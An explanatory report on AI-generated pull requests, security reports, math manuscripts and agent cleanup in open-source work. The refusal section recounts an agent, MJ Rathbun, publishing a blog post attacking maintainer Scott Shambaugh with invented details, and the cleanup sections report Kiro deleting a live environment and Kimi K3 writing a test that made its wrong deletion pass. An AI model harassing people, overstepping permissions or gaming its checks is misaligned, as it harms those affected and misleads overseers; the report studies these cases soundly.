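The 1,786 requests are a lower bound. Raskin and colleagues could find a request only if a maintainer had marked it with one of their search terms, and many maintainers close unwanted requests without comment. The search also missed anything deleted beforehand, and seven requests disappeared during the study. The growth over time is less certain than it looks, because "AI slop" became a popular phrase during the same period, and maintainers may have begun labelling requests they would previously have closed without comment.

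Two repositories accounted for about 42% of the requests. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 repositories had four or fewer. Without those two, 96.5% of requests were still closed without being merged, and the median time to closure was the same.

The number of requests closed or flagged without a stated reason does fall, from 439 to 100, when the two repositories are left out, so most of these requests came from them. The paper says that most requests received no reason, but 439 is only about a quarter of the requests examined. The counts in its table add up to slightly fewer than the total number of requests, so the table may leave some out, but the gap looks too small to turn a quarter into a majority. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, and also mention that a project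 may have a policy of not answering or may have discussed the request in private.

Maintainers' own estimates are much higher. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests is low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. The survey appears to be the one behind *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a report from the Linux Foundation and several partners.

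By contrast, Raskin and colleagues found flagged requests in fewer than 1% of their repositories. The two figures measure different things. The survey collected estimates, and its category "low quality or AI-generated" includes good changes made with AI. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. Raskin and colleagues counted only requests that a maintainer had openly condemned. The true share of unwanted requests probably lies between the two figures, but they are too far apart to say where.

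The survey suggests that a project's size does not protect it. Large projects have more reviewers, but their respondents reported the most slop, the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their main worry about AI-assisted work was burnout, while respondents from smaller projects worried most about code quality.

Contributors gave a more positive account. Six in ten said they checked AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before sending it, and very few said they sent it unchecked. They may well be telling the truth, but the Linux Foundation's survey probably missed many of the people who send a project one careless request and never return.

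### Security reports that repeat one another

Duplication is even harder to avoid with reports of security flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, said in spring 2026 that the project's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Help Net Security quotes him as explaining that different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. He wrote that anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume somebody else has found it too.

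Projects usually receive such reports in private, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before there is a fix. But privacy also stops a reporter from seeing that five other people have already reported the same flaw. All six reports may be correct, but only the first is new to the maintainers, who still have to read enough of the others to recognise them as duplicates. Afroz and colleagues note that the kernel project has since directed duplicate AI-generated reports away from its private list. Torvalds would rather that people also read the documentation and wrote a fix, which would give even a later report some value.

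Other reports describe no real danger. Jarom Brown, a security engineer at GitHub, told researchers that his team was getting many reports with no demonstration that the attack works. Some described theoretical attacks that turned out not to work when examined, or problems that GitHub had already listed as ineligible. Such reports take skill to reject, because the reader has to show that a plausible attack would fail. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation worries most about maintainers who deal with them alone. RedMonk quotes him as saying that these maintainers may not know how common AI-generated reports are, and so may waste a lot of time before realising that one is false.

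Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. He put the unplanned work for a maintainer at two to eight hours, which would be manageable at the old rate but not at the new one.

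Too many false reports can also drive away people who send good ones. Shubham Shah, an established security researcher, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate findings. He said he can't see himself continuing to send original research to some programmes he has helped for a decade, because they no longer distinguish him from someone with no track record.

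Neil's project now sometimes declines to issue a CVE for a minor flaw, partly because coordinating a private fix, a notice and a release takes substantial effort. The project can still repair the flaw, but someone who reported it only to get credit for a CVE won't receive that credit.

### What a refusal can provoke

Most contributors say nothing when their work is rejected. Raskin and colleagues found that contributors protested in 4.1% of cases, or roughly 73 requests. Some questioned the decision, asked the maintainer to reopen the request or denied having used AI, and a few lashed out. Each protest brings the maintainer back to a request he thought was closed.

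The attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 went much further. He had good reason to refuse MJ Rathbun's speed improvement to matplotlib. Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself, and had spent longer describing it and measuring its effect than writing the code would have taken. He did this to give a new programmer an easy first task, with help from the maintainers. An agent that finishes the task in minutes uses up that preparation, and the project gains no new contributor.

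In further discussion, the maintainers decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, and they would not have merged it from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human newcomer would also have resented the wasted effort. That is a fair criticism of offering the task, though a newcomer would at least have learned something from the review.

The agent's blog post addressed none of this. It argued that since the code was neither wrong nor harmful, Shambaugh must have closed the request out of prejudice. This assumes that a project has to accept working code. Shambaugh says the post used his own history of contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, presented invented details as fact and described him as insecure and threatened.

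Shambaugh spent hours writing a public reply on the day the agent's post appeared, because he wanted the true account to spread before people came to believe the false one. He informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica then ran an article about the incident that included quotations Shambaugh had never written. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had made up the quotations, but he now had more falsehoods to correct.

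It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Its activity on GitHub ran day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* urges caution about such stories because moltbook, a social network for agents, turned out to contain a great deal of human activity.

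The operator later came forward anonymously and said they had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests, with very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality described it as a programming god and included the instruction "Don't stand down." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but nobody can verify this. If the account is true, nobody reviewed the agent's response to a refusal before it was published, and the agent had standing instructions to push back.

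One case can't show how often this will happen, and an agent with milder instructions might have accepted the refusal. MJ Rathbun later apologised but kept sending pull requests to other projects, and its operator left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the public record.

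## How reviewers decide what deserves their attention

A maintainer can close a pull request in seconds, but only after reading enough of it to know that they should. When the queue is long, they also have to decide what to read first and what to leave. Maintainers used to rely on signs of care that they could check quickly, but an agent can now produce those signs for anyone.

### What a tidy request used to show

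Suppose two people each send a project a 40-line change with a clear description and passing tests. One spent a day working in the code and can explain why a simpler fix would not work. The other gave an agent a link to the issue and submitted the result without reading it. Before AI, the second person could hardly have written that description, because they would have had to understand the change to explain it clearly.

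*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of a useful sign for reviewers in terms of signalling theory, which deals with how people use visible signs to judge a quality they can't see. A sign is useful only while people who lack the quality find it hard to produce. A fluent description is now easy for everybody to produce, so it no longer separates authors who have the quality from those who lack it.

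Added tests have lost some of their value in the same way. One reviewer told Rahman and colleagues that he used to glance over new tests but now reads them with the greatest suspicion. In his experience, AI writes them in bulk and often invents the data or checks nothing of substance, while the coverage statistics look perfect. Agents' tests caught most of the planted bugs in the study by Goel and colleagues, but a reviewer can't tell a useful test from an empty one without reading it.

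The reviewer has to find out for himself what the change is for, whether anyone checked it and who will answer for it. That takes work even when he ends up rejecting the request.

### What reviewers say they look for

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries with code review experience. They emailed developers from repositories where agents were known to be active and from other mature projects, and posted the survey on LinkedIn. About 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were mostly written by AI.

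The table gives the main answers to two questions about such requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **Required before a detailed review** | |
| Automated checks or tests pass | 66.5% |
| Clear description or purpose | 56.9% |
| Evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| Explicit statement of who owns the change | 32.2% |
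| **Reasons to put off or skip the review** | |
| Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| Very large change, not split into parts | 51.0% |
| Changed behaviour without tests | 51.0% |
| Unfamiliar code without context or reasons | 46.4% |
| Failed checks that the author has not tried to fix | 39.7% |
| Author has not answered earlier comments | 33.9% |

Only 19.2% of respondents said they applied the same criteria whoever had written the code, but few would refuse work just because AI wrote it. Their answers suggest that most would be willing to review a request with a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, and evidence beyond a pass on the automated checks. It would also need an author who answers questions and someone to maintain the code once it is merged. Maintenance matters because a fault may surface months later, when the person who sent the change has gone.

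Reviewers now learn little from a good description, but a vague, generic one still shows that the sender hasn't taken the trouble to improve it. Almost two thirds of respondents treated that as a reason to wait.

Rahman and colleagues found that respondents were less likely to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even if all the automated checks passed. For simple cleanup, 86.2% were likely to accept a human's change and 73.6% an AI's. The gap was widest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without altering what it does, where the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%. This makes sense, because the checks cover only some of the ways in which refactoring might accidentally alter what the code does.

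These gaps are probably larger than the true differences. The question about AI always came after the one about humans, which invited a comparison, and its wording stressed the need for an explanation more. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds.

The survey also records what people say they do, and they may act differently with forty requests waiting. Only 12.6% said they would close a newcomer's request because it looked like unmodified AI output, and 55.6% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, half of the rejected requests that maintainers had labelled as slop were closed within about six hours. This doesn't contradict the survey, because a maintainer had already judged those requests to be slop. Still, Rahman and colleagues point out that closing requests quickly was the most common countermeasure in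 an analysis of projects' written AI policies. They suggest that individual reviewers may be more patient than overloaded projects, or that respondents may have given the answer that sounded fairer.

### Reviewability debt

Rahman and colleagues call the work that a poorly prepared request leaves to its reviewer "reviewability debt". It arises when a change looks finished but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is still unsettled. The name echoes "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. A project can deal with technical debt over months or years, but a reviewer has to deal with reviewability debt as soon as he opens the request.

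The agent that fixed the date-reading function in the first section also added an input check. If it had explained why, the reviewer could have agreed or disagreed with the reason. Because it didn't, he has to work out what the check does, look for code that relies on the old behaviour and guess whether the author meant to change it.

A change can be correct but still hard to review because the reviewer has to work out a lot about it. Even an unfinished change can be easy to review if the author explains what it is meant to do, what they have tested and where they are unsure.

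Reviewers can hand the work back to the author by asking questions, but then they have to write the questions, wait for answers, and return to a change they have half forgotten. They can also check everything themselves, or explain and teach less. One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, 43% expressed this kind of strain or frustration.

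The concept helps describe the problem, but nobody has yet measured it. Rahman and colleagues derived it from patterns in the answers, not from reviewers' hours or faults found later. A study could compare review times for requests that arrive with reasons and test evidence against those for similar requests that arrive without them.

### What a filter can do for a crowded queue

Reviewers can use a software filter to do the first sorting. How much this helps depends on the filter's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of the queue that is unwanted.

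A hypothetical filter catches 80% of unwanted requests and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The table shows its results on two queues of 1,000 requests each.

| | 25% unwanted | 90% unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted requests flagged | 200 of 250 | 720 of 900 |
| Good requests flagged | 75 of 750 | 10 of 100 |
| Share of flagged requests that are good | 27% | 1% |
| Unwanted requests let through | 50 | 180 |
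| Good requests let through | 675 | 90 |
| Share of requests let through that are good | 93% | 33% |

In the first queue, most requests the filter lets through are worth reading, but 75 of the 275 it flags are also good. A project that closed flagged requests automatically would turn away the people who sent those 75. It would do better to have a person review the flagged requests.

In the second queue, almost all the flagged requests are unwanted, and the project could close them with little loss. But among the requests the filter lets through, the reviewer still gets two unwanted ones for every good one. To raise the share of good requests in that group to nine in ten, the filter would have to catch about 99% of the unwanted requests while still flagging only 10% of the good ones.

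Projects therefore need to handle the same filter differently, and a policy can become harmful when the queue changes. A maintainer who starts closing flagged requests unread during a flood of bad ones should reconsider once it passes, because a larger share of the people he turns away will then have sent good work.

### Predicting how much discussion a request will need

A different kind of filter is meant to identify pull requests that will take a lot of attention, whether or not they are good. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, built one from 33,707 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 GitHub repositories. They counted the reviews and comments on each pull request and defined the top 20% as high-effort.

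Their model makes its prediction when the request is opened, before anyone has looked at it. Its inputs include the number of lines added and deleted, the number and types of files changed, the programming language and which agent wrote the code. It also uses the description's length and whether it contains a plan, which the model detects from words such as "steps:". Dao and colleagues trained the model on the oldest 80% of the requests and tested it on the newest 20%.

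The model achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.96, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen high-effort request above a randomly chosen other request about 96% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Dao and colleagues also express the result as a "review budget". If a project can give special handling to only 20% of its requests, and picks those with the highest scores, it will catch 69% of the high-effort ones. A random 20% would include about a fifth of them.

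Most of the model's predictive power comes from the size of the change. The number of changed lines alone gives an AUC of 0.93, so a maintainer who sorted the queue by length would do nearly as well. The other inputs matter more in repositories the model has never seen, where its AUC falls to 0.83 but size alone gives only 0.65. A project that adopted the model without training it on its own history should expect an AUC closer to 0.83.

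Among requests of under 51 lines, the model's AUC was again 0.96, but only 3.5% of the requests it ranked in the top fifth turned out to be high-effort, presumably because so few requests of that size are. Among requests of 124 to 324 lines, about half of those ranked in the top fifth were high-effort.

The paper advises maintainers to ignore descriptions in the first round of sorting, because a language model given only the text scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing. This advice goes a little too far, since the length of the description was one of the three most influential inputs in the paper's own model. Reviewers may also learn what a change is for from text that doesn't help predict the number of comments.

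The score predicts how many reviews and comments a request will attract. It doesn't measure whether maintainers want the change, whether the code is correct or how long anyone will spend on it. If a maintainer reads a request for an hour and closes it without commenting, it counts as low-effort. A valuable new feature may count as high-effort because people care enough to discuss it. According to the abstract, the work is meant to help maintainers quickly reject "costly, low-quality agent contributions", but the model doesn't measure quality.

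A filter based on size would also miss much of what maintainers call slop, because the requests in Raskin and colleagues' collection were typically no larger than ordinary ones. Dao and colleagues recognise that such a filter is unfair to large but necessary reorganisations, and suggest exempting requests linked to an issue. But two thirds of the requests labelled as slop were linked to one, so the exemption could let many of them through.

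The data may also come from a friendlier setting than the one most maintainers complain about. About 28% of the requests were merged within a minute, which is hardly enough time to read a stranger's code, so many of them probably came from people running agents on their own projects. The model seems best suited to planning, such as making sure someone has a free afternoon before opening a large request, and it gives a poor reason for rejecting one.

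### Judging the sender or the work

Maintainers disagree about how much it should matter who sent a submission. Checking an account takes seconds, and Raskin and colleagues recorded suspicious profiles among the more common reasons for refusal. The security researcher Shubham Shah complained that experts have to wait behind many careless reports, and a good record can spare them that wait.

About 17% of those who discussed unequal effort with Rahman and colleagues took roughly the opposite view, that reviewers should judge only the work, looking at correctness, quality and ownership, however the author had produced the code. Judging by reputation is hardest on people who have none. Rahman and colleagues cite Pinto and others, who found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. A project that lost them would lose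 little code this year, but it might also lose some of its future maintainers.

A third of the respondents (33.1%) said they would hold a newcomer to a stricter standard than an established contributor if they suspected the newcomer of sending AI-written work in passing. This caution may partly explain why projects merged a smaller share of one-time contributors' requests in 2025. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of people whose requests had been turned down said the experience had discouraged them.

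Judging submissions only on their merits is slow, for code changes as well as security reports. To reject a refactoring this way, a reviewer has to find a case where the program now behaves differently. A volunteer with an hour a week can't do that for every submission, and if he tries, good newcomers wait longer too.

Most respondents preferred to judge senders by their behavior in the current request. Asked what would make a newcomer's AI-written request credible, 82.4% gave a high rating to a professional response to the first feedback and 81.2% to real evidence of testing. Only 23.4% gave a high rating to an active GitHub profile, and 21.3% to a promise to keep contributing. Judging behavior is fairer than judging reputation, because a complete beginner can do well.

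But the most highly rated sign appears only after the reviewer has read the request and commented on it, so it can't help him decide whether to start. Rahman and colleagues argue that a person can hardly respond well to feedback without understanding the change, but an agent can write the response, so the sign may not stay reliable. The operator of MJ Rathbun told it to answer comments itself, and a maintainer who asks a question may get a fluent reply from the same model that wrote the code.

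Reviewers also wouldn't filter out many bad contributors by waiting for them to stop responding. Dao and colleagues examined 2,364 agent-written requests that had received human feedback and found that only 3.8% were abandoned. They used a strict definition, counting a request as abandoned only if the project had rejected it and no new commit had followed within 14 days of the feedback.

One compromise is for reviewers to use the sender's record to decide what to read first, but judge each submission on its merits. This is reasonable if a project gets through its whole queue. If it never does, the submissions at the end are never read, and a newcomer whose work is among them is in effect rejected without a reason. Such projects need either a way to shorten the queue, such as disclosure rules or a cap on open requests, or evidence that is quick to check and hard to fake.

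### Evidence that a machine can check

Mathematics comes closest to having such evidence. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

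Mathematicians had not asked for this. Peter Woit points out in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that an independent advisory group had recently called on AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI did consult the group about how to publish, and says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the group's advice. A mathematician who has spent years on one of the problems can't very well ignore a claim that a model has solved it, even though nobody has to accept or close a manuscript the way a maintainer does a pull request.

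Finding the relevant papers took work. *« De la pure folie »* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez, reports that some academics needed almost an hour just to skim the contents and abstracts. Woit scrolled through a long list before realising that it covered only a fraction of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formally verified proof.

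Formal verification here means writing a theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can check that each step follows from the rules. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that when OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, each came with a formal proof. The document ran to 249 pages, so a reader who trusts the software could save a lot of work by leaving the steps to the computer.

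Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in October. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. A complete Lean proof would normally expose a wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Other accounts credit outside experts.

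A complete Lean proof shows that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but someone still has to compare that statement with the claim in the paper. If the formal version contains an extra assumption, Lean can accept a proof of something weaker than the claim in the paper's title. Experts quoted in the Developpez article said that the Lean code was slow to assess and sometimes did not match the manuscripts.

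Lean doesn't check where the ideas came from either. All ten August results had passed, yet experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Only a reader who knows the literature will notice that. A valid proof can also be impossible to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

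The two releases also differed in who answered for the work. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said it had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. In the October release, it called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. It promised corrections and has kept the earlier versions public, so the manuscripts have a maintainer, but readers had to do more of the initial checking.

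The sender's name mattered a great deal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them. That would have been a sensible way to save time, but he might have missed something important. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, counted dozens of results in the release that he considered remarkable.

Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers could then have started with papers whose logic a computer had already checked, and focused on what the theorems meant and whether they were new. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, someone has to read the mathematics to find out whether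 it contains errors.

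## Cleaning up what was accepted, left behind or released

A rejected pull request leaves nothing in the project to remove, so cleanup concerns the artifacts that nobody stopped. Some are leftovers in the operator's workspace, such as scratch files, old branches, outdated notes and background programs that are still running. Others are unrequested changes that someone has merged, and newer work may already rely on them. The hardest to deal with are posts, packages and messages that have reached other people.

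### What developers discard before saving it

Developers discard much of the code agents write before it enters a project's history. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) measured how much they discard, using almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and records which lines of each commit came from the agent and which from a person.

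About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and either they or the agent rewrote the remaining 11%. When the agent had written at least 99% of the committed code, 65% of its output was committed, compared with 56% when the developer had written more of it.

Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean better code or less careful checking. There is some reason to suspect less careful checking, because an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones.

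These survival figures exclude sessions in which a person wrote all the committed code. Any code the agent wrote in those sessions was not committed, so the overall share that survives is probably a little lower. Deleted code isn't always unrequested, because a developer may ask for a feature, look at it and change his mind. An extra function that he never noticed also counts as surviving. The sample consists of early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and they may not check code the way other developers do.

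### Leftovers in the workspace

Deleting a scratch file is quick, but finding out whether anybody needs it takes work. A script called test2.py could be something an agent wrote last week to check its own work, or a colleague's unfinished experiment. An old branch may hold the only copy of a fix, and a forgotten background process may be the server for tomorrow's demonstration.

The agent that made a file is best placed to remove it, because its session log shows what it created. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant of that name, makes this a standing rule. The agent must write its temporary files to one folder, delete them all at the end and list the folder's contents to confirm they are gone. It may not report success while any remain. It also may not delete files it did not create, since the folder may contain the developer's work or files from another session.

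An ordinary instruction to tidy up made no difference in the one direct test described earlier. This rule might work better because it requires a check, but the agent still does the check itself.

Another approach is to give each task a temporary workspace. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents each work on a separate copy of the application. Each copy has its own logs and performance data, which disappear when the task ends. Nobody has to sort through them afterwards, but someone has to save anything worth keeping before the task ends.

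Deleting something still in use can do far more harm than leaving a stray file. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes a Financial Times report about Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, engineers there let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a cost calculator that customers used was disrupted for 13 hours.

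An agent sent to remove leftovers could make the same mistake as Kiro, though the report doesn't describe Kiro's task as cleanup. Orosz holds the engineers responsible and suspects they had given Kiro overly broad permissions. An agent doing routine tidying seldom needs permission to delete anything except its own files.

### How a leftover becomes accepted

A leftover can become part of the accepted version without anyone approving it. Soliant Consulting's *AI Path Residue* gives an example from its author's work. He was following instructions to install supporting software for three parts of a project. His first command failed because the installer treated a folder's name as the name of an online package. After finding the right command, he asked an AI assistant to make the instructions clearer. The assistant wrote out the correct commands and added a comment explaining the form that had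 failed.

The comment was true, but it answered a question that most later readers would never ask. Soliant Consulting calls such traces "path residue". Someone rewriting the instructions six months later might assume the comment was there for a reason and carefully preserve it. The conversation that would explain it is gone, or in a chat log they can't see. Leaving the comment alone seems safest, and it looks more deliberate the longer it stays.

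Starting a new session with the assistant doesn't help, because the comment is now in the file. A duplicate document can become accepted the same way, especially if it is newer than the official one.

Later agents can repeat mistakes left in a repository. Lopopolo reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, copies existing patterns, including poor ones. His team tried putting all its guidance into one large instruction file, but the file filled up with outdated rules that the agents couldn't distinguish from current ones.

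However, a leftover can mislead an agent only if the agent comes across it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) accounts for this in its experiment, which uses cleaner and messier versions of the same repositories. Its tasks involve the parts where the two versions differ most, and the task descriptions name no files, so the agent has to explore. An operator who tells the agent exactly which file to edit may avoid much of this problem.

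Soliant Consulting recommends asking the assistant to review recent changes and remove anything that is there only because of the steps taken to reach the result. When a reader asked how to tell residue from helpful context, the author replied that it was a judgment call, because a note that looks useless now might later stop someone from repeating a mistake. Even the comment about the failed command could help the next person who types it. One option is to put the explanation in the commit message, where anyone who wonders about a line can look it up.

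### Changes that someone has already merged

An unrequested change often enters a project in the same pull request as a wanted one. Reverting the pull request would remove both, so someone has to pick out the unrequested lines and check whether later code depends on them. For example, if a colleague's new code calls a helper function that the agent added unasked, deleting the function will break the colleague's code.

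Agents are not yet reliable at this kind of work. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 tasks from 34 Python projects. For each task, they put code that a project had deleted back into its current version. They kept only cases where the old code made at least one test file fail. An ideal solution would delete exactly the restored code, which averaged 257 lines across about 16 files.

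The agents had an hour for each task and could not see the tests used for scoring. GPT-6 Astra did best. It removed 76% of the obsolete lines on average, but it passed all the tests in only 23% of its tasks. In 12% of all the failed runs, the agent had deleted at least 90% of the obsolete lines.

Some agents also treated old code as if the project still needed it. In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method for saving data and, in the same session, wrote a second method to go with it.

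On a subset of 40 tasks, the agents failed most of the time even when told which files contained obsolete code. The information raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 15% to 27.5%, but DeepSeek's fell from 20% to 17.5%, a difference of one task. The agents still had to work out which lines in those files the rest of the program used.

Yuan and colleagues also asked three models to repair the program without mentioning cleanup. The repair score in the table is the average share of failing test files that the agent fixed. A run counts as zero if the agent broke a test file that had been passing.

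| Model | Obsolete lines removed when asked to clean up | Removed when asked only to repair | Repair score when asked to clean up | Repair score when asked only to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

When nobody asked for cleanup, the models removed about half as much old code as when someone did, yet they repaired the program about as well. An operator who looked only at the test results would not notice how much old code remained. Leaving it isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that deletes code without being asked also exceeds its task, but it means that somebody has to request the cleanup.

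The experiment was harder than ordinary cleanup in one respect, because Yuan and colleagues had removed the project's history, which a developer would normally use to see who added a line and why. It was also easier, because the obsolete code always made a test fail. In ordinary cleanup, a surplus function that an agent added last month may break nothing, so nobody looks for it.

### Documents that change during other edits

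Tests may expose an unwanted change in code, but a ledger or a recipe usually has none. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), by Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research, examines what happens to such documents when a person asks a model to make a series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and Python programming.

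The researchers paired each edit with its opposite. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, they then tell it to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both jobs perfectly, the ledger's content will be the same as at the start, so any difference is a change that nobody requested. They ran ten such pairs in a row, making 20 edits.

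They wrote a separate scoring program for each field so that harmless differences in form would not count. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The table shows how closely the documents matched the originals, with 100 meaning no loss of content. The last column gives the share of runs in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points.

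| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost or altered about 25% of the content on average. Large single losses accounted for about 80% of the damage, so a person who spot-checks a few edits could easily miss the one that did the harm. The strongest models also tended to make entries wrong rather than delete them. Wrong entries can be harder to notice, because a missing entry may leave a gap or change a total, while a wrong date in a long list looks like the other dates.

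Of the 19 models tested, 17 preserved Python files almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Evidence from coding agents may therefore overstate how safely agents edit other kinds of documents.

Each task's folder also held related documents that the model did not need, and removing them raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. This gives an operator some reason to clear away stray files before the next job. The extra documents were ordinary reference material, though, so the test doesn't show how much harm an outdated copy would do.

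Laban and colleagues warn readers to interpret the scores in light of the test's conditions. After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps and says it does not measure task success or how users fare. Giving the models tools to run code and edit files had not helped, but Microsoft points out that the setup was simple and that commercial products can add checks.

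These cautions are reasonable, even though they come from a company that sells such products. Few people would repeatedly split and merge the same ledger, and newer models may do better. But the design is directly relevant to cleanup, because half of the edits were attempts to undo an earlier one. Restoring a copy saved beforehand is much better than asking a model to reverse its own work.

### Regular cleanup and what checks it

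Some teams have made cleanup a regular job. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes began with an empty repository in August 2025 and decided that Codex would write every line. After five months, the repository had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven.

For a time, the team spent every Friday, or 20% of the week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". If everyone took part, this took three person-days a week with three engineers and would have taken seven with the larger team. Lopopolo writes that this "didn't scale".

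The team then wrote down rules for the code, such as using a shared helper function instead of writing a new one each time. Codex now regularly searches the repository for code that breaks them and opens small pull requests to fix it. Most of these take a person less than a minute to review and can then merge automatically. Another recurring task checks for documentation that no longer matches the code.

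Lopopolo does not say how much time people now spend on these reviews in total, so the time saved is unknown. His account also comes from the company that makes the product, and the code is for an internal test version, where he considers mistakes easy to correct. He acknowledges that the team does not know how well a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

Orosz reports that Dax Raad, the creator of the coding agent OpenCode, warned his team that agents discourage people from reorganising code and do not make the team faster. The section on his warning is titled "more time spent cleaning up".

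If agents do the cleaning, their changes need checking too. At OpenAI, automated rules, tests and other agents do most of the checking, and people may review a change but do not have to. A reviewer can probably confirm in a minute that a small edit replaces one helper function with another, but finding out whether fifteen other files still depend on a function takes longer.

An agent's own tests are weak evidence that it has cleaned up safely. In one of the *RepoClean* tasks, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current program needed. It then wrote a test checking that the method was gone, and the test passed. But one of the project's existing tests failed because it called the missing method.

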